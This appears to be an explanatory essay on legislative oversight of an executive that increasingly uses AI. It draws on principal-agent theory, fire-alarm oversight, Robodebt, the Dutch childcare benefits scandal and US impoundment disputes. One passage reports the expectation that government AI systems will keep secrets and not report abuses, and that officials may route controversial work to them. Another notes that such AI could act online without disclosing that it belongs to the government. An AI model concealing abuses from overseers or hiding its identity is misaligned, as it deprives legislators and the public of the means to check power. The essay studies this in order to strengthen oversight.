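# Can legislatures oversee an executive that runs on AI?

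## What does a legislature need to know to check an executive, and what does AI change?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's monitoring of how the executive carries out the law and spends public money. Legislatures pass laws and budgets, but departments and agencies carry them out, and very little of that work comes back for a vote. In the United States, the first formal investigation came after a coalition of Native American tribes defeated General Arthur St. Clair's army in November 1791. A House of Representatives committee asked for testimony and the administration's papers. President George Washington cooperated, but concluded that a president ought to refuse papers whose disclosure "would injure the public". The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's guide for members of Congress and their staff, traces to that episode the lasting practice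 of presidents complying with requests by default while claiming a right to make exceptions.

Both habits depend on somebody in the executive knowing what happened and being able to produce the papers or testify. Executives now do a growing part of their work with AI systems, built in-house or bought, that analyse, draft, decide and occasionally act ("executive AI"). To judge whether legislators can still find out enough, we first need to establish what they needed to know before executives used AI.

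### Two gaps in what legislators know

Economists call the relationship between a legislature and a department a principal-agent problem. The legislature (the principal) hands a task to the department (the agent), which has its own aims and knows more about its own conduct than the legislature does. This information asymmetry has two parts. Hidden information is what the department knows and the legislature does not, such as the true size of a backlog, the likely cost of a ship, or what the department's lawyers think a statute permits. Hidden action is what the department does out of the legislature's sight. For example, the legislature may not know whether inspectors visited a plant, or whether anyone read an application before rejecting it.

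Legislators cannot learn what an agency knows or what it does from results alone. A programme can fail because the task was hard or because officials neglected it, and legislators may struggle to tell which. So they use mandatory reports, testimony and rival experts to learn what the agency knows, and audits, records and insiders willing to talk to learn what it does.

American agencies also answer to the president, who has a version of the same problem. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a law professor's lecture on AI and presidential power, recalls Harry Truman's prediction about his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, who would sit in the Oval Office giving orders: "And nothing will happen." A tool that gets agencies to carry out the president's orders would not necessarily help Congress, and could well harm its oversight, because the officials who stall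 on an order are sometimes the ones who tell a committee about it.

### What each lever requires

Congress's best-known check on the executive is the power of the purse, its control over what public money may be spent on. An appropriation, the law that lets the executive commit money, sets a purpose, an amount and a period, and it may forbid particular uses. To write a good one, legislators need to know what the agency did with last year's money and whether it is being honest about what it needs next year.

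Congress can also change the law and create, reorganise or abolish agencies. It needs to know how agencies make decisions in practice to do this well. A statute requiring an official to "review" each case achieves little if the official approves a program's output in four seconds.

To investigate the executive, a legislature needs a lead and enough knowledge of which records exist to demand the right ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Watergate committee learned of President Nixon's Oval Office tapes only because one witness raised the possibility of a recording system and staff then asked another witness about it. To decide whether to confirm a president's nominee, senators need to know the nominee's views and the agency's current policies. If software decides the agency's routine cases, they would also want to know who can change its instructions.

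Several offices supply or control this information. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the administration's budget and releases appropriated money to agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the comptroller general, is Congress's audit office. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, estimates the cost and economic effect of legislation. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers research questions from members and committees.

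All this describes a presidential system, in which voters choose the executive and the legislature separately and rival parties may control them. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Canada's, the government usually has a majority in the elected chamber and holds office only while it keeps that chamber's confidence. The chamber has more formal power than Congress because it can dismiss the government in one vote, but its members mostly belong to the governing party and are reluctant to embarrass it. Scrutiny therefore falls largely to the opposition, committees and the audit office, which is why an opposition member chairs the Public Accounts Committee in the British House of Commons.

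The contrast has exceptions. Minority and coalition governments must bargain for votes, and a president's party in Congress often behaves like a parliamentary majority. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing that would cover document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity. Ranking members, the senior members from the minority party, can request information, but individual legislators cannot issue subpoenas, and the majority controls the committees that can.

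### Following $100 million

Suppose Congress appropriates $100 million for grants to repair rural water systems, available for one fiscal year (October to September). Legislators see everything at this stage because they wrote the appropriation, though they relied on a budget request that the agency prepared and the Office of Management and Budget approved.

OMB then apportions the money, which means releasing it to the agency by period or project. It might release $25 million a quarter, on the condition that the agency first submit a spending plan. A 2022 law required OMB to post these documents online. A legislator who reads them can see the amounts and the condition, but not the conversations that led to the condition.

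The agency then invites applications. Say 900 towns apply and the agency signs grant agreements with 140 of them, worth $96 million in total. Each signature creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. Public databases later list the winners and the sums, but not how the agency ranked the 900 applicants, which is the step where a model might have done the scoring. The remaining $4 million expires at the end of September, after which the agency can no longer commit it. The account balance doesn't show whether there were too few good applications or someone wanted the money unspent. The second would be an impoundment, which is executive action or inaction that delays or prevents spending.

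Payment may take years, as towns dig trenches and send in bills. Treasury accounts show money leaving, and award records show who received it, but neither shows whether anyone can drink the water. Legislators learn that from auditors, inspectors and constituents, often late. Legislators see the most at the start, when they act themselves, and the least in the middle, when officials choose among applicants.

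### How much AI executives use

Figures for the American executive show AI use growing fast in late 2026, though most come from officials promoting the technology. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OMB disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses across the federal government for 2025, 70% more than the year before. One is a Bureau of Prisons system, still in development, that would estimate new inmates' potential for misconduct and assign security levels. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone lists 367 systems, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). Some assist clinicians during care, and others help process benefits.

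The Pentagon has moved fastest. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The department started with about 80,000 users of generative AI. A senior official told a conference that by September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reported that staff had built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that the department planned to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure from another official, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million users in total. The officials may have counted different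 people or different dates, but a legislator could not tell from the press reports.

User counts are also a poor guide to what depends on the output. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses over three years, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by Rogelberg. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) that advanced AI had yet to transform how the executive branch functions.

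Agencies are uneven in how well they supervise their own AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks the AI's work as it goes. He would give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor the networks continuously and have the tools "report back to us". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes a customs adviser at the same event who wanted to keep the human. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. An office with so few staff may be unable to tell a legislative committee what the department's software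 did.

The Pentagon has also begun using AI to write its reports to Congress. It owed Congress about 500 mandatory reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, and another official said his team had called its AI-generated report its best in five years. These are the department's own assessments, and Rogelberg regards the quality of the work as an open question. Much of the 200 hours was surely drudgery, but officials spent some of it reading their own files. If they skip that reading, the department may send Congress a clearer report but have nobody who can answer follow-up questions.

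### Why AI might favour the executive

Rozenshtein argues that AI will concentrate power in the White House in several ways. AI-driven attacks will give presidents grounds to invoke emergency powers. Automated surveillance will let the government enforce laws against everyone, whereas limited staff once forced it to be selective. Machine-written messages can flood public debate. And a model trained on a president's speeches and past decisions could screen memos and rulings throughout the government, in effect applying the president's views even to minor decisions such as wetland permits.

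The most direct threat to oversight is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". The inner box is an AI system whose outputs even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is national-security secrecy, under which Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to check the executive. Speed makes both problems worse, since a cyber operation may finish before anyone can brief a committee.

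O'Keefe and colleagues state the general claim more carefully, as a hypothesis about what happens if nobody adopts countermeasures. The executive can act as a unit, has more tasks to automate than Congress or the courts, and holds the data those tasks generate. Congress, by contrast, is "a 'they' not an 'it'." Its 535 members are divided by party and have trouble agreeing on their institution's interests, let alone defending them.

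This argument rests on structure and on precedents such as Lincoln's use of the telegraph to direct the Civil War, and nobody has measured the shift. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith, another scholar of presidential power, doubted that a system could learn the preferences of a president who changes his mind. He doubted still more that the US government had the competence to build one within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that the system need only be a better agent than the present bureaucracy, and that an executive 10% more powerful would already be a very large change. This narrower claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because a 10% shift would be difficult to distinguish from the other changes in power between the branches.

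A more serious objection is that AI could narrow the information gap. Human administration leaves poor records because officials settle things by telephone, forget their reasons, and reconstruct them for the hearing. A system that scores grant applications can store the input, the output, the model version, and who approved the result for each one. Auditors who used to sample 50 files could test all 900. AI also lets everyone do analysis with less labor, and a committee with a handful of staff may gain more from a capable assistant than a department that already employs thousands of analysts. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves ask whether AI could give Congress expertise to match the executive's, and whether designers could make executive AI send committees real-time updates.

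The objection is right about what the technology permits. But a log, the record a computer system keeps of its inputs, outputs, users and actions, helps a legislature only if the agency switched logging on, kept the log and hands it over. However easy analysis becomes, it can only use the data the agency releases. If expertise becomes abundant, the main limit on oversight will be access to records, which the executive or its contractors hold. That makes document retention, which the two ranking members asked about in October, a good place to start.

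Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, namely whether legislators can see what executive AI does, whether they can understand it, and whether they can act on it. In the case of the water grants, seeing means learning that a model scored the applications at all, and getting the scores. To understand them, someone working for Congress has to be able to tell whether the scoring followed the criteria in the statute or, say, favoured towns that could afford a professional grant writer. A committee might have every log and still be unable to tell. To act, legislators need to move before the agency has signed the agreements, and with enough votes to make a difference. Rozenshtein is most pessimistic about this last question, because a president can veto any bill that restricts the executive's own AI, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

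## How do legislators learn that something is wrong when administration is automated?

A committee needs a reason to demand a log. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways legislators find one. In police-patrol oversight, they look for problems by examining a sample of what the executive does. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for citizens, interest groups, journalists or insiders to report a problem before acting. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress could rely on alarms instead of patrols, and that an agency will often behave if it expects somebody to complain. They were replying to scholars who had taken the shortage of patrols as evidence that Congress had lost control of the agencies.

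### Why legislators prefer alarms

Relying on alarms takes legislators little effort, since other people do the watching. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, adds two electoral reasons to rely on them. First, constituents care about the problems they report, whereas a member who spends a month reading inspection files may find something that matters to no constituent. Second, a member who resolves a reported problem can take the credit.

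Congress created many of the procedures that alert it to problems in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take comments from anyone interested and address the evidence they submit. A trade association that reads the announcement can contact a member of Congress before the rule takes effect. Software changes may bypass this process. An agency could well treat a change to a scoring model's threshold as routine maintenance and not announce it, even if the change leads to more refusals than any rule the agency issued that year.

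### When to believe an alarm

The people who sound alarms usually have a stake in the outcome. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) points out that they are by definition the groups a decision affects, and that their reports are not necessarily credible. Their complaints are also lopsided. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021), drawing on earlier work by the economist Canice Prendergast, explains that people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. If a benefits system made 10,000 mistaken payments and 1,000 mistaken refusals, a legislator who relied on complaints would think the system was too strict.

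In two 1994 papers, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* and *Learning from Oversight*, Arthur Lupia and McCubbins worked out when a legislator can learn from an alarm that may be false. In the first paper's model, an agency proposes a policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the existing one without knowing what the proposal would do. An outsider who does know reports that the proposal is better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy, but may be lying. With probability v, a third party then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied incurs a penalty t. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself before it decides.

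Four things help the legislature to learn from the report:

- lying carries a penalty;
- an informed party has to do something visible and costly, which it would not bother to do over a trifle;
- the outsider probably wants the same outcome as the legislature;
- there is some chance that a third party will check the report.

None of the four conditions is normally enough by itself to guarantee that the legislature learns from an alarm. But if all four are missing, it learns nothing from the alarm, and if investigating is also too expensive, it effectively gives up control of any decision it delegates.

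The penalty also lets the committee rule out small lies, though it still can't be sure that any given report is true. An outsider who lies expects to lose t × v, the penalty times the chance of exposure. Suppose a lobby group puts the damage to its reputation at 10 and the chance of exposure at 0.3, so that it expects to lose 3 on average by lying. It will tell the truth if it stands to gain 2 by misleading the committee, but it may lie if it stands to gain 8.

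Complete computer records should make complaints more likely to be verified, provided the agency releases them. But AI also makes complaints easier to write, which weakens them as evidence. McCubbins noted that taking part in an agency's rule-making is expensive, so a group that does it shows that it is serious. If a group can produce a 20-page submission in ten minutes, the submission is much weaker evidence of seriousness. Legislators will then have to give more weight to who is complaining and whether anyone can check the complaint.

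### What automation does to each alarm

People harmed by an automated decision may not know that a machine made it, or that anything went wrong. In the water-grant example, the town that a model ranked 141st learns only that it did not win. It would have learned the same thing if the scoring had been sound, so its mayor has no particular reason to complain. Organised groups are better able to detect problems, because a national association could compare the results of 500 member towns and spot a pattern that no single applicant could see. In some cases the victim may not know whom to accuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that government AI systems may be able to act online without revealing that they belong to the government.

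Insiders have often revealed wrongdoing that its victims could not. The My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 all became public because employees or officers spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI systems will not speak up by default, because their makers will engineer them to keep government secrets. They add that officials who understand this may assign their most controversial work to AI systems.

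Suppose that each official who knows of an abuse has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 officials know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). If software does the work and only three officials know, the chance falls to about 6% (1 − 0.98^3). Each of the three would need about a 29% chance of reporting the abuse to bring the overall chance back to 64%.

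Real insiders do not act independently, because they talk to one another and one person's leak can encourage the next. People in a small group might also be less willing to leak than the arithmetic implies, because a minister who knows that only three people saw a file can work out who leaked it. But an engineer with the complete logs could bring a committee far better evidence than a clerk who saw a few odd cases. These effects seem unlikely to offset a tenfold difference, though nobody has measured them.

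Many governments say that an official still reviews the machine's output, which would leave at least one person who could notice and report an abuse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. It concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shirk responsibility for harm. An official who approves nearly all of the software's recommendations will rarely notice an abuse worth reporting. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture thinks cuts have made it necessary to drop the reviewer altogether, but that removes even the small chance that a reviewer would notice an abuse.

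Automation also lets a mistake affect more cases before complaints add up. Suppose the first appeals take eight weeks to reach a legislator's office. By then, a clerk who misreads a rule and gets 20 cases a week wrong will have made 160 errors, while software that makes the same mistake in 20,000 cases a week will have made 160,000. Legislators will hear more complaints about the software, but only after the damage is done. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point about courts, which may not have time to stop an unlawful action and can then only award compensation.

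### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme reached roughly 20,000 cases a week without using machine learning. Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, compared the earnings people had reported to it with the annual income figures employers had reported to the tax office. When the two differed and the person did not supply evidence such as payslips, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and assume the person had earned the same amount every fortnight, even though the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

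Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, at $1,000 each. She then appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and gets a bill. An Australian Senate committee document identified people with insecure or variable incomes as the worst affected, and these are the people who move on and off benefits.

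Centrelink had previously followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. Online notices started in September 2016, and people noticed at once because they were being told they owed money. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* describes the flood of complaints that followed. A Senate committee took up the complaints and in June 2017 recommended that the government halt the scheme immediately. The government refused and kept raising debts from averaging alone for another 29 months, until November 2019. It stopped only when it was about to concede in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. A case that a legal aid office brought on behalf of one woman forced the concession.

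By then the Senate had ordered another inquiry, *Centrelink's compliance program*, which its Community Affairs References Committee began on 31 July 2019. The deadline was 4 December, but the Senate extended it six times, finally to May 2022. The committee spent much of its effort trying to find out what legal advice the government had received. Stuart Robert, the minister for government services, refused to produce the advice. He claimed public interest immunity (an Australian minister's claim that releasing information would harm the public), arguing that disclosure would damage the government's position in court. Sadler reported in *Senate orders release of robodebt advice* that the Senate ordered him to produce it anyway.

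*Centrelink's compliance program* (2020), the committee's September report, dealt with three such claims, two over legal advice and one over an executive minute. Government senators dissented. That month, InDaily's *Senate call for independent review into Centrelink robo-debt* (2020) reported that the committee wanted the whole programme terminated and independently reviewed. A government spokesperson said it would "await the final report". In October, the Australian Greens' *Government defies Senate and fails to provide information on legal advice* (2020) complained that Robert had ignored the Senate's resolutions. The Greens, as an opposition party, had a political interest in making this complaint, but the refusals did continue. Government News reported in 2021 that officials were still claiming immunity after a class action had settled, on the grounds that further lawsuits were possible.

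The government claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, and a Federal Court judge put the total at A$1.76 billion or more. One of those people told the Senate committee that they were informed by telephone of a change in their circumstances that had never happened. *Robodebt*, a 2022 blog post, reprints this testimony from the committee's May 2022 report, along with the committee's view that critics had credibly called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

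An election that month brought in a new government, which set up a Royal Commission on 18 August 2022. Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported on 7 July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In 2014, before the scheme began and almost five years before the averaging stopped, the social services department's own lawyers had advised that averaging did not comply with the law.

In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the people raising the alarm had an obvious motive to lie, since each would save money if the debt disappeared. The legal advice could have confirmed their complaint, but the immunity claims kept it from the senators. Although it is hard to blame the computer for that, automation did account for the scale of the problem and for an error that officials answering the telephone could neither see nor explain.

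### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands the software was closer to AI. The tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and from 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International, received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

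The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials' harsh reading of the law ruined them. If a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs, or could not document them, officials reclaimed the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters and denied them ordinary repayment plans.

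In 2014 the tax administration stopped paying benefits to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax administration, concluded in a March 2017 memo that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until late 2020. The National Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 after examining the treatment of 232 families.

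Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* kept publishing. Omtzigt's persistence was unusual because he belonged to a governing party. Ministers' answers were late or incomplete, partly because Dutch governments had long refused to release documents recording officials' "personal policy views". Cabinet minutes published in April 2021 showed that in 2019 ministers had complained about Omtzigt and other critical members of their own coalition, and had discussed what to withhold from parliament.

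Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 2020 and questioned ministers and officials under oath that November. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, appeared on 17 December 2020, 40 months after the Ombudsman's and more than six years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits. The committee found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed parliament for passing such an unforgiving law. Officials then estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, a figure that later rose. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, but an election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister.

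Insider alarms failed worse here than in the 2% illustration. Palmen knew and said so in writing, but a warning that stays inside a department does not inform the legislature. The parents could complain about the bills but not about the scoring, because they could not tell that nationality had counted against them. The regulator's finding came seven years after the model went into use.

People raised the alarm in both countries despite the automation. But Robodebt and the Dutch affair came to light because the victims received large bills and some fought back. When a model ranks some applicants lower, or never selects a certain kind of polluter for inspection, no bill alerts anyone to the problem. These two cases therefore probably make alarms look more reliable than they are.

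### Could patrols take over?

Legislators or their auditors would not have to wait for a victim to complain if they examined cases themselves. Traditionally, they examine a sample. Suppose officials get 0.5% of decisions wrong, and errors occur independently of one another. A sample of 200 decisions then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of including at least one error. An auditor would need a sample of about 600 to raise that chance to 95%.

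Now suppose that software gets every seasonal worker's claim wrong and everyone else's right, and that seasonal workers make up 0.5% of claimants. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, and a random national sample of 200 files still has a 63% chance of including an error. But auditors often pull their files from one office or one month. That does no harm when errors are independent, because any 200 files are as good as any others. When one faulty rule causes all the errors, an auditor who samples a city office with no seasonal workers will find none, whether they check 200 files or 2,000. The formula treats each file as a separate chance to find an error, but the auditor's only chance was in choosing the office. Even when a sample does include an error, a single wrong file looks like an isolated slip, and the auditor has to think to ask whether a rule produced it.

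With complete logs, auditors could check every case, as with the 900 grant applications, and once they understood one error they could find all the others like it. For example, when the Australian government announced in May 2020 that it would refund 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging, it could identify them from its own records, and it presumably could have done so years earlier.

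A check on automated decisions has to compare them with the law. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended. The fault was in the system's specification, so nearly all the debts would have passed a test against it. A lawyer could have found the fault by comparing the averaging rule with the statute, which would have taken perhaps an afternoon and required no logs.

Legislators also have to want to monitor agencies routinely, and the American evidence on this is discouraging. *Congressional Oversight* (Kamarck, 2016) reports that House committees other than appropriations held 782 oversight hearings in the first six months of 1983 and 287 in the same months of 1997. Kamarck attributes the lack of routine monitoring partly to polarisation, which rewards the search for scandal, and partly to cuts in committee staff. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2017) counted only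 hearings critical of agencies and found a marked increase over a generation, to a median of 221 a year in the House. Both could be right if Congress has replaced routine reviews with hearings held in response to problems.

*Republicans’ Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), a partisan memo by Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee, gives a more recent count. According to the memo, the full committee had held no hearing between 4 March and 17 April 2026, the date of the memo. The military and foreign affairs subcommittee had held none since June 2025, the federal law enforcement subcommittee none since September, and the subcommittee responsible for information technology none since December. Subcommittees had instead held five "roundtables" in 2026, including one on AI and American power. Witnesses at a roundtable do not testify under oath, and members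 cannot move to issue subpoenas.

The Democrats say Republican leaders were afraid of losing committee votes. Since July 2025 the committee had passed seven subpoena motions with support from both parties and against the leadership's wishes, mostly in its investigation of Jeffrey Epstein. The memo reads like campaign material, but anyone can check the hearing dates. Glenn Grothman, a Republican subcommittee chair, gave a compatible reason at one roundtable, saying that members of both parties had been interrupting hearings with motions on unrelated topics. On either account, the committee lost some of its routine opportunities to question agencies under oath because of a dispute about something else.

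Hearings are only part of oversight. Selin and Moore's *Keeping tabs on the executive* describes an investigation that began in 2019, when journalists revealed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. Committee staff reviewed posts, emails and inspectors' reports, and published their findings two years later without holding a hearing on the group. A committee could investigate an AI system in the same way, and that work would not appear in a count of hearings.

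Hearings seem to change what agencies do. Feinstein collected 14,431 agency "infractions", meaning criticisms of how agencies enforced rules, ran programmes or managed staff, and checked whether each came up again the following year. Those that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Committees choose their subjects, so some of the difference may reflect problems that agencies were about to fix anyway. Every infraction in the data came from an inspector general's report, a GAO list or a newspaper editorial, so the data would not include a fault in a scoring model that nobody had noticed.

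## Can a president refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated?

Congress can also know what the executive has done and be unable to stop it. In 2025 and 2026 President Donald Trump's administration withheld billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, and sometimes announced that it was doing so. These disputes are not about AI, but they test whether a legislature that knows of a breach can enforce its own decision. If it can't, a committee might obtain every log of an agency's scoring model and still be unable to get a grant paid.

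### How the Impoundment Control Act works

In 1972 Congress passed a water-pollution law over President Nixon's veto. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to release only $5 billion of the $11 billion the law provided for sewage works over the first two years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the agency had to release the full amount. By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. According to *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide to the law by the audit office GAO, the Act rests on the premise that the president must obligate appropriated money unless a law lets him withhold it.

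Under the Act, the president can withhold money in two ways, both of which begin with a "special message" to Congress. The first is a deferral, a temporary delay that must end by the close of the fiscal year. The president may defer spending to provide for contingencies, to make savings when requirements change or operations become more efficient, or where another law specifically allows it. Disliking the programme is not an allowed reason.

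The president may propose a rescission, which is a permanent cancellation of funds, for any reason. He can then withhold the money for 45 days, not counting longer recesses, while Congress considers a bill to cancel it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill, he must release the money and can't propose to cancel it again. Limits on debate let the Senate pass a rescission bill by simple majority. Congress used this process in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. It was the first time since 1992 that a president had used the Act to get a rescission bill passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

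Suppose the president wants to cancel the $100 million for water grants. If he sends the message on 1 March and Congress does nothing, he has to release the money in mid-April, and the agency still has five months to sign agreements. If he sends it on 1 September, the money expires on 30 September, before the 45 days end on 16 October.

The comptroller general reviews each message and reports any impoundment that the president failed to disclose. If an agency still withholds the money unlawfully, the comptroller general can notify Congress, wait 25 days and sue. The only such suit as of early October 2026 came in 1975, when Comptroller General Elmer Staats sued the Ford administration over housing subsidies. The administration released the money before the court could rule.

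As a result, no court has settled whether an officer of Congress can bring such a case. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the comptroller general executive powers, because Congress can remove whoever holds the post. An administration that was sued would surely cite that case.

### Which delays break the law

Agencies often spend slowly for ordinary reasons, so GAO has to distinguish an impoundment from a programmatic delay, its term for a hold-up in the normal work of running a programme. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, compared several of GAO's decisions from July 2025. The Interior Department and the Energy Department had both paused grants after Trump ordered agencies to review their programmes. Interior restarted its water-recycling payments about a month later, said nothing in the programme had changed, and missed no statutory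 deadline. GAO found no violation. Energy stopped awarding 2025 grants for energy upgrades at public schools, saying it had to check that applications matched the administration's priorities, and did not indicate it would resume. GAO found that Energy had broken the law.

The president may not withhold certain funds, even if he sends Congress a message, because another statute requires the agency to pay them out. One example is the funding for Head Start, which provides preschool services for low-income children. The Department of Health and Human Services never announced a cut, but K-12 Dive reported that grant recipients got about $825 million (34%) less between 20 January and 15 April 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. GAO found a violation, partly because the Head Start Act requires the department to pay in most circumstances.

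GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about some of the money for a small agency that supports libraries and museums. The institute had not answered GAO's questions, so GAO relied on sworn testimony, court cases, spending data and the institute's website.

The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, held up money in two ways. GAO found that it terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025. The agency also published no notices of grant review meetings from 22 January to 3 March. The panels that judge applications cannot ordinarily meet without such a notice, and the agency needs their reviews to make new awards. According to The Washington Times (2025), GAO calculated that the agency had obligated $8 billion less between February and June than in the same months of 2024, out of roughly $46 billion for the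 year. A legislator looking only for a refusal to spend could easily have missed the unpublished notices, because they look like a clerical matter.

Staff cuts can have the same effect. In July 2025 GAO cleared the Department of Homeland Security over layoffs in three offices that handle complaints about its conduct. A budget official had sworn that the offices were still spending their money, and a department may redirect any savings to other lawful purposes in the same account. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, a decision of 7 October 2026, GAO ruled against the department. It had laid off the people who administered grants at its Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the agency then awarded fewer grants and left money unspent.

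Both agencies had lump-sum appropriations, which cover several purposes and let the agency choose among them. Congressional committees often say in reports how they want an agency to divide a lump sum, but those instructions are not binding unless the law incorporates them. The agency must still spend the sum on something the appropriation allows. GAO's *U.S. Department of Education*, issued the same day, applied this rule to grants for campus childcare. The department had invited no new applications in 2025, but GAO found no violation because the law did not require the department to fund that programme and it had spent at its usual rate.

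A third decision from that day, GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, dealt with money the government had already promised. The EPA had obligated over $1.5 billion for Community Change Grants. In early 2025 it decided to end the programme, paused payments and later terminated the grants. Congress then cancelled the programme's unobligated balances, but not the money the agency had already committed. GAO found that the EPA had broken the law both by pausing the payments and by terminating the grants without sending Congress a message.

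Russell Vought, the director of OMB, says GAO decides these cases according to which party holds the White House. His best evidence is probably GAO's 2021 decision to excuse the Biden administration's pause in building the border wall as a programmatic delay. But GAO also cleared Interior, Homeland Security and Education under Trump, which it would not have done if it simply opposed him.

The bigger weakness is that GAO's decisions come late and are not binding. The health research money was for fiscal year 2025, which ended a year before GAO published its finding.

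### The pocket rescission of August 2025

A pocket rescission is a rescission request sent so late that the money expires while the president is withholding it. On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire at the end of September. The 45 days for which a president may withhold money while Congress considers a request would have run until at least 12 October. This request was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026).

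The message went out within hours of a court ruling about who may sue. Non-profit groups that receive aid grants had sued in February over earlier withholding, and in March a district judge ordered the administration to make the money available. On 28 August the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set aside part of that order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that the groups' complaint was that the president had violated a statute, and that Supreme Court precedent did not let them turn that into a constitutional claim. The court also found that they could not enforce the Impoundment Control Act through the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, because Congress had assigned its enforcement to the comptroller general. The court did not decide whether the groups could sue to enforce the appropriation itself.

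On 3 September, District Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to obligate $10 billion in expiring aid, including the money in Trump's message. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the order, but on 9 September Chief Justice John Roberts paused the part covering that money. On 26 September, four days before the money expired, the Supreme Court extended the pause for the roughly $4 billion still in dispute, with three justices dissenting.

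Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) quotes the main parts of the Court's short, preliminary order. The Court said the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' suit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. It added that the order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits", which left open whether a pocket rescission is legal. But the money expired at the end of the month, so the interim order had the same practical effect on the groups as a final one.

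### OMB's argument and GAO's replies

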